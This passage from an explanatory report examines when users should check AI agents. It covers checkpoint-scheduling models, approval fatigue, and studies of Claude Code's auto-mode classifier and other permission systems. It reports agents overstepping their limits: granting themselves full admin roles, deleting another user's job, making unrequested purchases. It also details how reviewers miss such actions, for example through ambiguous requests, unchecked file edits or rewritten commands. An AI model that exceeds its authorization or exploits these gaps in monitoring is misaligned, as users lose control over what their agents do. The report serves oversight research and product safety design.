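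V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33

Now go back to the beginning and suppose the user checks only at the end. Call the expected cost E. If step 1 was wrong (probability 0.1), the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the process starts again. If step 1 was right and step 2 wrong (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes one, with V(1) still to come:

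E = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), which gives E = 1.69 / 0.9 ≈ 1.88

If the user checks after each step, call the cost S. The first check costs 1. Nine times in ten, step 1 is right and V(1) remains. Otherwise the user inspects one step, the agent redoes it, and the process starts again:

S = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + S), which gives S = 2.4 / 0.9 ≈ 2.67

The same equations give the other rows of this table.

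| Success per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.08 | 2.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.6 | 6.07 | 6.00 |

At 0.6 the two schedules take almost the same time, and they tie at about 0.62. Above that, the extra check takes more time than it saves. As the agent approaches perfection, the times approach 1 and 2, the time needed for one confirmation and for two.

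The middle check has a different effect depending on step 1. If step 1 is wrong, the check saves the agent from redoing step 2. If step 1 is right, the user has made an extra confirmation, though they have one step fewer to inspect if step 2 then fails. The middle check is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p) × r + p × (1 − p) × d > p × c

When p is 0.9 and all costs are 1, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.9, so the user should wait. If redoing a step cost 10 instead, the left side would be 1.09, and checking each step would cost slightly less than waiting (4.67 compared with 4.88). How often to check therefore depends on the cost of redoing a step as well as on reliability.

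### More reliable agents and longer tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran the model on an image-editing task of 16 steps, with 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 for each step of diagnosis and 10 for each redone step. When the agent's success rate per step was 70% or less, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step. The number of checkpoints fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. About 15% of such tasks would still contain an error at that rate (1 − 0.99¹⁶), but finding it at the end is quicker, on average, than pausing for checks along the way.

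This does not mean that checkpoints disappear as agents improve, because people also give better agents longer tasks. A rough calculation shows how the two trends interact. If the user checks every n steps, confirmation costs c/n per step. An error costs about half an interval of diagnosis and redoing, n(d + r)/2, and happens on a fraction 1 − p of steps. When errors are rare, the sum of these is lowest at

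n ≈ √(2c / ((1 − p)(d + r)))

With the image-editing times, the formula gives a check about every 4 steps for an agent that gets 91% of steps right, and about every 12 steps for one that gets 99% right. At 99%, a 200-step task would still need about 16 checks. Because the number of checks grows with the square root of the error rate, the agent has to make a quarter as many errors for the user to check half as often.

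The best spacing between checkpoints can vary within a task. In another simulation, four steps in the middle of the task had a success rate of 75%, while the others had 90% or 95%. The best schedule put more checks among the four less reliable steps. When later steps took longer to confirm than early ones, the best schedule spaced the checks further apart towards the end.

In the first version of their paper, posted in October 2025, Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% on long tasks for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Those rates are now out of date, and a product that used them today would probably interrupt people too often. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating them with the agent's own record. For instance, if the starting estimate is 90% and counts as nine successes and one failure, ten more successes raise it to 19 out of 20, or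 95%. How much weight to give the starting estimate is an open question, and the answer may differ between a familiar website and one that has just changed its layout.

### The experiment

The researchers then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community, most of them frequent users of language models. Participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped from a list, edited images and played Overcooked. They supervised each kind of task once with each schedule, in a balanced order and with different content. The agent worked at a fixed speed and made its error at the same point in both versions of a task. The errors came from failures of real agents, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock or going to the tomato dispenser instead of the onions.

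| | Shopping | Image editing | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Success rate per step used by the model | 87.5% | 91% | 93% |
| Average time, check only at the end | 273 s | 233 s | 314 s |
| Average time, intermediate checks | 225 s | 216 s | 265 s |
| Reduction | 17.44% | 7.46% | 15.64% |

Overall, intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. This figure is best read as approximate because the averages for the three tasks don't combine exactly to give the overall averages, and the statistics for Overcooked seem to cover 41 people instead of 48.

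People spent more time on confirmation, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less waiting for the agent to redo work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to think about.

Intermediate checks saved the most time when the error came early. They cut completion time by about 29% with an early error and about 2% with an error in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% with a late error. Early errors may be common in practice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace where the fault began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault began 18% of the way through. However, in 37 of the 88 runs where the model's answer could be compared with human labels, people had marked a later step as decisive than the model did.

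Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work, and most (81%) agreed that the checks reduced errors, though this was their impression rather than a count of errors caught.

An important limitation of the comparison is that all six of its trials contained an error. Each participant also did one trial without an error, which kept them from always expecting one, but the comparison excluded it. At the success rates the model used, the agent would finish about a third of each kind of task without a mistake. Intermediate checks can only add time to those tasks, so the average saving in ordinary use could be smaller than 13.54%. It could also be larger if a task contained several errors.

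A single check at the end is also a weak baseline, and the experiment did not include checks at regular intervals, plan reviews or approval prompts. Zhou and colleagues did simulate schedules with randomly placed checks, ranging from about one check in total to one after every step. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these, which had the same number of checks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing roughly the right number of checks. A product might do nearly as well with a simple rule such as "every four steps", if its developers had a good estimate of the agent's error rate.

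Participants also sat in front of the simulation and spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent. Someone who leaves an agent to tidy an inbox while they have lunch loses very little by waiting, but a checkpoint would make the agent wait for them, which would count as a longer confirmation time in the model. In the two-step task at 0.6, raising the confirmation time from 1 to 5 makes a single check at the end clearly better (15.4 compared with 19.3).

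Some people wanted checks at different points from those the model scheduled. One participant wanted more checks for an elaborate job such as planning a trip, and only a final check for groceries. But the model scheduled checks more densely for shopping, because it had the lowest success rate per step of the three tasks. The participant was thinking about how much the result mattered, which the model leaves out.

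### What the model assumes

The model requires every result to be clearly right or wrong. An agent in the first study sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants found it hard to say whether this was a mistake. Many mismatches over goal or method are also hard to judge.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) avoids this requirement. In its model, an agent produces a document or website in stages, and the loss at each stage is the distance between the agent's work and what the user had in mind. The distance grows the longer the agent works without a review, and each review removes only a fixed proportion of it. Luo and Ding prove that, for a fixed number of reviews, the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on, so the user should check most often near the beginning. The proof relies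 on later reviews taking more effort, because there is more to read. This agrees with the simulation by Zhou and colleagues in which later confirmations took longer. But Luo and Ding's principle covers only how to space a given number of reviews, whereas the model by Zhou and colleagues also determines how many to have.

The second assumption is that errors persist until the user corrects them. In three of the Overcooked trials, participants noticed something odd but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to fix it. If agents often fix their own mistakes, early checks are worth less than the model calculates. The failed runs studied by Wang, Wen and colleagues support the assumption. In 31% of them, a person, agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed it. However, runs in which the agent fixed its own mistake would probably have succeeded, so a collection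 of failures would not include them.

The model also assumes that users check accurately. When a user confirms a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and never returns to them. A user who approves a wrong date at the first checkpoint therefore does more harm than one who skips the check, because any later diagnosis starts after the mistake. In the first study, five of the 40 trials included an error that the participant did not identify, even though participants knew they were there to check. The model could include a probability that the user notices an error, but someone would have to measure it for each kind of check.

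Finally, the model assumes that the agent can redo any step in a known amount of time. It also assumes that the second attempt has the same chance of success as the first unless someone updates the probability, which is probably too pessimistic when the user's correction was clear. Redoing a step is a realistic remedy for repeated edits to an image, but not for sending an email.

### Why it cannot decide when to approve an irreversible action

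In this model, a check always comes after the step it covers. Suppose the inbox agent writes a message to the client and then sends it. If the agent has a 0.9 chance of getting each step right and all costs are 1, the best schedule under the model is one check at the end, when the client may already have read the message. The case for a single final check gets stronger as the agent becomes more reliable, and the consequences of a wrong message make no difference because the model includes only time.

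Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that later versions replace redo time with a broader cost that includes money, emotional costs and risk, and they raise the possibility of mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions. The first suggestion helps only in part. Suppose a mistake with the sent message costs 1,000 instead of 1, and each step still has a 0.9 chance of success. The expected cost is then about 224 if the user checks only at the end and about 114 if they also check the draft. The model would now put a checkpoint before the agent sends anything, which is an improvement. But nearly all of the remaining 114 comes from mistakes in the sending itself, such as a wrong recipient, which the user can discover only after the message has gone.

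An approval prompt would let the user catch both kinds of mistake in time, as long as the agent can then send only the displayed message to the displayed address. Estimating the time saved doesn't show which actions need such a prompt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

The agent also has to stop while it waits for an answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if the agent keeps working while a request is pending, the user's refusal may arrive after later steps have already taken effect. In the inbox task, the agent could keep archiving newsletters while the user reads the draft, because they are easy to restore. It should not update the client's calendar invitation to the new time, because that would tell the client about the change before the user had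 approved the message.

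## Do approval prompts catch unwanted actions, and do automated reviewers do better?

An approval prompt lets the user stop a wrong message before it goes out, but only if they notice the problem. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many prompts, makes them less likely to notice. Some products therefore use an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a human approval. The largest experiment comparing the two comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, has an automated reviewer called auto mode. Anthropic was testing its own product, so outside researchers' results matter too.

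### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, which corresponds to the 3% rejection rate mentioned earlier. Anthropic thinks the later figure suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The increase may reflect a change in which users see prompts rather than in how carefully they read them.

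As with plan rejections, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people refused the right requests. If a user would object to 30 of 1,000 requests, refusing exactly those 30 gives an approval rate of 97%. Refusing 30 at random gives the same rate but stops only about one unwanted action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest more direct measures. One is review time. If people spend less time on each prompt but approve just as many, or spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, their attention may be fading. Another is to plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff.

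### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic planted an error of this kind in a study of 1,053 professional testers, paid through a research vendor, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands.

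The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the number of commands that only auto mode blocked (800) and the number that only the people blocked (6). The numbers that both or neither blocked follow by subtraction. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. However, people might review actions more carefully if a filter passed them only a few.

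People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but not most of the failures, because about five in six people approved the command even early on. Some may not have understood it, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The post also doesn't specify whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

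The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also could not use a person's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what they want. A clearly dangerous command is a bad idea whatever the user had in mind, but an email to the wrong client looks safe to anyone who doesn't know which client the user meant.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The day after the post appeared, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he believed confirmation fatigue was real and that auto mode was better than constant approvals. But he pointed out that 11% of the commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation.

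### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user's or company's rule that forbids an action or always requires a prompt takes effect before the classifier sees anything. According to the March post, tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, then run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and file operations outside the project.

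The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees' work. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the classifier also missed more actions it should have blocked.

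The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision, or tool results, so malicious instructions on a web page do not reach it. But it may lack the information to tell where a detail came from. If the inbox agent had such a reviewer and proposed an email to Tom Baker, the reviewer could not tell whether the agent had found his name in the calendar or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some context, such as whether code is going to a public or private repository.

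The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. Auto mode should block the deletion. The inbox agent would make the same kind of guess if it picked the client whose meeting looked most likely.

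Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organizations can add their own bans. A user who wants to take a banned action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. These bans still depend on the classifier recognizing what an action does. In the March tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

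When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, or stops if it is running without an interface for requesting them. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

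### When the user's words set the limit, and when they don't

Someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked it. This was a scope mismatch, because the role included the requested access but also the power to change or delete everything else. A person in a hurry might well have approved it, since assigning a role was a normal part of the task and the role's name might not have shown how much it allowed.

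The classifier could compare the words "read-only" with the role, but many requests contain no such limit. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. An earlier approval of a similar action can mislead the classifier in the same way. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

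Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Careful review would also help the user who keeps unanswered messages in the inbox as a to-do list. If they never mention this, a classifier that reads only their messages to the agent has no basis for blocking it from archiving everything. The user would see the problem immediately if they read a list of the messages to be archived.

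### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, both from 0 to 10. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action with a severity of 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

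These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often each mode leads to harm. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including six with serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out.

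The users had also chosen their own modes, since auto mode was not yet the default, and those who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier systems. Many had set broad standing permissions that let some commands run without a prompt, so the manual sessions do not show what happens when a person reviews every action. A model produced the ratings, and Anthropic does not say how well they matched human judgments. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

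### What outside researchers found

Auto mode does much worse when a request leaves its limits unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 prompts in which the goal was clear but the targets, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorized. This was partly because the classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Among the 160 actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

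Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. They made their prompts deliberately difficult, so their figures are not an estimate for everyday use. They also tested the version available in April, which Anthropic has since changed. Even so, short requests often leave the scope open, and these requests are the most likely to cause a mismatch.

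*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers would allow actions that a task did not need, using 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In one task, the user wanted to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, and the unnecessary actions included paying a stranger and checking the account balance. The study weighted actions by harm, so an irreversible action involving money or another person counted 27 times as much as a harmless read.

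By this measure, auto mode allowed about 30% of the unnecessary actions, while four other systems allowed 8% to 11% when they used the same model to make decisions. Auto mode lowered task completion by only 3.4 percentage points. But Progent, one of the other four, allowed only about 10% and did not lower completion, although it worked with a different agent model. Stricter control therefore does not always reduce task completion. Some unnecessary actions may also be acceptable to users, who might not mind, for example, if the agent checked the balance.

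The researchers had to tell Claude in its background instructions to propose these actions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. This shows that auto mode relies heavily on the user's words, which makes it less helpful when the user has phrased the request badly.

A person or a classifier may not be able to tell what a command will do just by reading it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. The approval prompt would look the same in two projects, but because the command follows instructions stored in each project, it could remove only files that the computer can recreate in one and also delete the source code in the other.

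Wu and colleagues found harm in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks that risked various kinds of harm when they used auto mode, and in 19.7% with no approval. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. They ran auto mode with another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these are not the rates Claude Code users would see. The runs without approval also used different agent software, which makes the small differences hard to interpret.

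Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and shows the reviewer what it changed. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced harm on the tasks with hidden dangers from 62.7% to 6.9%. They had built that set of tasks themselves, but the size of the drop suggests that showing reviewers a command's effects helps a great deal. For the inbox task, an agent could archive messages in a copy of the mailbox and report which ones had disappeared. It could not test an email to a client this way, because the important effect is on the person who reads it.

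Another possible remedy is a second automated reviewer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,215 access requests under written policies. The best model tested wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Adding a second reviewer prevented the wrong approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests. The study did not test auto mode, but its results suggest that a good model can apply written permissions accurately, so the poor results Ji and colleagues reported may have more to do with unwritten permissions.

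Jing and colleagues also show why counting blocked actions can mislead. With one answer format, a smaller model failed to give a usable decision in about three-quarters of cases. Each failure blocked the action, so it looked like a refusal even though the model had not made a judgment.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack auto mode. In one of these tests, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through malicious content succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the company's latest models ran without auto mode or approval prompts, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent.

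### What one prompt is worth

A simple calculation shows when a prompt is worth the interruption:

value = p × c × L − r

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful or unwanted, c is the chance that the user catches such an action, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and r is the time it takes to read the prompt. The table below gives L and r in seconds. The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

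| Action in the inbox task | p | c | L | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive one newsletter | 2% | 17% | 60 s | 3 s | −2.8 s |
| Email the client, early in the session | 5% | 17% | 3,600 s | 10 s | 20.6 s |
| Email the client, after 50 prompts | 5% | 5% | 3,600 s | 10 s | −1 s |
| Permanently delete 212 messages, early in the session | 20% | 17% | 14,400 s | 10 s | 479.6 s |

The newsletter prompt takes more time than it saves. Fatigue has little to do with this, because even a user who caught every mistake would save only 1.2 seconds on average. The email prompt is worthwhile early in the session, but not after 50 other prompts have reduced the user's attention. Each routine prompt takes time to read and can also make a later, more important prompt less effective. An agent that archived newsletters without asking would save reading time and might also make the user more likely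 to notice a wrong recipient in an email.

These catch rates are only stand-ins, because people may recognize the wrong client much more easily than a dangerous shell command. If the user caught half of all wrong emails, the prompt would be worth 80 seconds (0.05 × 0.5 × 3,600 − 10). To use the formula with confidence, a product team would need to measure the catch rate for its own prompts, for example by planting errors.

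An automated reviewer gives the user nothing to read, but it sometimes blocks an action they wanted. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each mistake wastes 30 seconds, the user loses an average of about 0.12 seconds per harmless action. It can therefore check thousands of actions that would not be worth a person's time to review. But if an action is unwanted only because of a preference the user never stated, the reviewer's catch rate may be close to zero, and a prompt to the user could be more useful.

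### Asking for a reason before approval

Mitchell and colleagues propose making some approvals more demanding. At high-stakes moments, a product could ask a short question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also ask users to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not sway them. For a few consequential actions, the agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. In the inbox task, the user might have to type the client's name before the agent reveals the address it has chosen.

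A question like this takes time, so it is worth asking only before important actions. Suppose it takes 20 seconds and raises the catch rate from 17% to 40%. For the client email in the table, the higher catch rate would save another 41 seconds on average (0.05 × 0.23 × 3,600), about twice as long as the question takes. For the newsletter, it would save less than a third of a second.

The proposal comes from a position paper, which does not test it. The closest evidence is the experiment on plans by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, which used similar questions but tested writing, not actions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. If users began to answer without thinking, the questions would add to the approval fatigue they were supposed to reduce.

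Mitchell and colleagues argue that better prompts are not enough, because long use of automation can weaken the skills needed to supervise it. They recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest letting software check whatever doesn't require human judgment and grouping related actions so a person can review them together. A user might then review the newsletters as a single list and have more attention left for the email to the client.

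## Where do current products put plans, approvals and limits?

Whether a user sees an approval prompt depends on the product's default settings, which changed repeatedly during 2026, so a description from June may be wrong by November. Most of what follows comes from the companies' own documentation, which is good evidence of how a product is meant to behave but weaker evidence of how it actually behaves.

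### The default settings

The details for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Permission modes* as of 24 November 2026. Those for Codex come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of 7 June and *权限* ("Permissions", the Chinese edition of a shorter guide) as of 3 September. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, as of 1 September, covers the connected apps through which ChatGPT can also act, such as a mail or calendar account.

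| | Claude Code | Codex | ChatGPT's connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user see a plan first? | Only in plan mode, which is optional | Only if the user chooses to plan first | A card describes a single action, not a plan |
| What needs approval? | A classifier reviews most shell commands and network requests; a few actions still go to the user | Internet access, edits outside the workspace, and app actions marked as destructive | Higher-risk actions, which ChatGPT may also refuse outright |
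| What runs without asking? | Reading and editing files in the project folder, and whatever the classifier allows | Reading and editing files in the workspace, and routine local commands | Low-risk actions |
| Who can change the default? | The user; administrators can set it or switch modes off | The user; organizations can rule out some modes | The user; workspace policies take priority |
| What enforces the limit? | Software enforces rules and an optional sandbox; a second model judges most other actions | The operating system enforces the sandbox; a person or second model judges requests to leave it | Account permissions and workspace policies; OpenAI does not explain how ChatGPT rates risk |

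Plans are optional in both coding agents, but Microsoft's Magentic-UI prototype starts work only after the user accepts a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the user can edit the plan in a text editor before any work begins. The first option in the approval menu accepts the plan and puts the session in auto mode, so a user who likes the plan may also give up approving individual edits. A second option accepts the plan but keeps those approvals.

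Anthropic has moved the Claude apps in the same direction as Claude Code. On 22 October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of these apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The version of OpenClaw that Pochampally and colleagues tested was less restrictive. It sent an email to a professor without first showing it to the student. OpenClaw is open-source software that people set up themselves, so other installations may have different limits.

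### How the main controls work

The simplest approach is to require approval for each action. As of June 2026, Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* said that its agent, Work, stopped before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in an outside system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that its workspace agents, which companies build for their staff, also need a person's approval by default for any action that changes something. This approach is easy to understand, but the inbox agent would have to ask before archiving each newsletter or group of newsletters.

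ChatGPT's connected apps divide actions by risk instead. Users can require approval for every action, for everything except reading, or only for higher-risk actions. The last option applies unless another setting overrides it. A fourth level, which allows everything without approval, isn't on the standard account-wide menu but may be available for a single app or account. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending messages, deleting files, making purchases, changing security settings and sharing health information. They also include creating or editing a file, so a user can't tell from the label "low-risk" exactly what will run without approval.

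A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach. In Codex, the operating system blocks commands from writing outside the workspace, which is normally the current folder and some temporary folders. Network access is off by default. If a command needs more access, Codex can ask the user or an automated reviewer to let it run outside the sandbox. The reviewer can allow that one request but does not enlarge the sandbox.

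Sandboxes work well for limiting an agent's scope, because software can check a file's location without information about what the user wants. Without that information, sandboxes can't protect a file that the user wants to keep but the agent has permission to change. Anthropic warns that a command in Claude Code's sandbox can still delete the working folder. Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox unless the user chooses a stricter setting.

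Allow and deny rules are more specific. A deny rule in Claude Code blocks matching actions in every mode, while an "ask" rule prompts the user even in auto mode. OpenAI lets Codex users allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands with a given prefix. Users can also make chosen files unreadable to the agent, which is what the programmer who relies on .gitignore to hide passwords needs. Rules can also apply to the details of an action. Administrators of OpenAI's workspace agents can restrict the values an app will accept, and might use this to let an agent send email only to addresses inside the company.

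Command rules match the text of a command, so a rule against one deletion command doesn't stop a script that deletes the same files another way. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness for a feature called Code Mode, in which Claude can run commands in forms that the rules don't match.

User takeover lets the user do some steps instead of the agent. In ChatGPT's agent, users could take control of the browser to enter a password, and OpenAI stated in June 2026 that the system took no screenshots during this. By late August, according to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT's cloud browser instead stopped at a login page and showed a secure form. A separate model first checked where the data would go and whether the page looked like phishing, and users could inspect the address. These measures protect the password, but the agent can still act in the account after the user signs in.

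Automated review replaces the user's answer to an approval prompt. Claude Code's auto mode judges most actions that could have effects outside the project folder. Codex's Auto-review checks only actions that already need approval, so anything the sandbox permits runs without review. If the check fails to give a verdict, Claude Code and Codex both refuse the action. CoCo, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, shows the user an ordinary prompt instead, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes* as of June 2026. A prompt suits someone at the keyboard, but refusal is better when the user has left the agent running overnight.

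### A purchase in ChatGPT and Claude Code

Suppose a user asks for a printer cartridge costing less than $40, and the agent finds one for $35.

ChatGPT's controls depend on how it shops. OpenAI lists purchases through a connected app among the actions that may need more review. Under the default setting, ChatGPT should either show the user a card naming the app and the proposed purchase, or it may refuse to make the purchase. The user can allow the purchase once, but ChatGPT does not offer to remember the approval if the action needs additional safety review.

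If ChatGPT uses its cloud browser, the user signs in through a secure login form, and the agent then fills the basket. According to Spur, a company that sells customer-messaging software, the browser prompts the user before bookings and payments. As of 22 July, only weeks before the login form arrived, OpenAI was still advising users in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* to keep to public websites that needed neither a sign-in nor a payment.

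OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* promised that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence", and AARP quotes a similar promise about purchases. Neither statement shows whether separate software would stop the browser from paying if the model failed to ask. This matters because Operator bought eggs that a journalist had only asked it to find.

Claude Code could buy the cartridge through a tool that connects it to a shop. If the tool's maker has marked it as requiring user interaction, Claude Code shows the user a prompt, even in auto mode and even if a rule allows the tool. An "ask" rule for the tool gives the user the same protection. Without the marking or an "ask" rule, the classifier decides whether the request authorized the purchase. Anthropic publishes a list of actions that the classifier blocks by default, but the list mostly covers code, data and computer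 systems and does not include ordinary purchases. "Buy me a cartridge for under $40" probably authorizes the order, but "find me a cartridge" should not. A user who wants to see the final price every time is better off with an "ask" rule.

### A deleted folder in Codex and Claude Code

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent decides to delete a subfolder of old photographs that the user wanted to keep.

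Codex's default depends mainly on the folder. If the folder is under version control, Codex recommends a mode in which it can edit files and run routine commands there without asking. By those rules, it could delete the photographs without a prompt. Codex also makes the project's Git history read-only, but the user could use it to recover only photographs that Git had already recorded. If the folder is not under version control, Codex recommends read-only mode and would have to ask before deleting anything. It would also have to ask if the photographs were outside the workspace.

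This default is sensible because it gives the agent more freedom where mistakes are usually easier to reverse. But it applies to the whole folder, and a version-controlled project often contains files that Git does not track.

In auto mode, Claude Code sends a shell deletion command to a classifier, whose default rules tell it to block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Before some destructive commands, Claude Code also checks for work that Git hasn't saved and gives the classifier the result. The classifier should therefore block the deletion unless the user has named the folder and asked for its removal, rather than just saying "tidy up".

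In Claude Code's other modes, the result would be different. Manual mode would show the user a prompt. The acceptEdits mode would delete the photographs without asking, because it automatically approves common file commands in the working folder, including deletion. Its name suggests that it covers changes to text, so some users may not expect it to delete files.

Claude Code has a separate check for especially damaging deletions, such as deleting the user's home folder or the whole working folder. In auto mode in a terminal, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the deletion if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking. If the user is away, some of the agent's work therefore goes undone, but the user keeps the files. The check looks for only two deletion commands, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some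 cases.

The two products would fail in different situations. Codex's sandbox would reliably protect photographs stored outside the workspace but not untracked ones inside it. Claude Code's classifier could protect both, but only if it classified the command correctly.

### Why "ask me first" is weaker than a gate

A user can type "ask me before you delete anything" into any of these products. The agent reads this as part of its instructions, so the request works only if the agent remembers it, recognizes that an action counts as deletion, and decides to stop. With a gate outside the model, other software intercepts the agent's attempt to delete a file and either refuses it or waits for an answer, even if the agent has forgotten the instruction.

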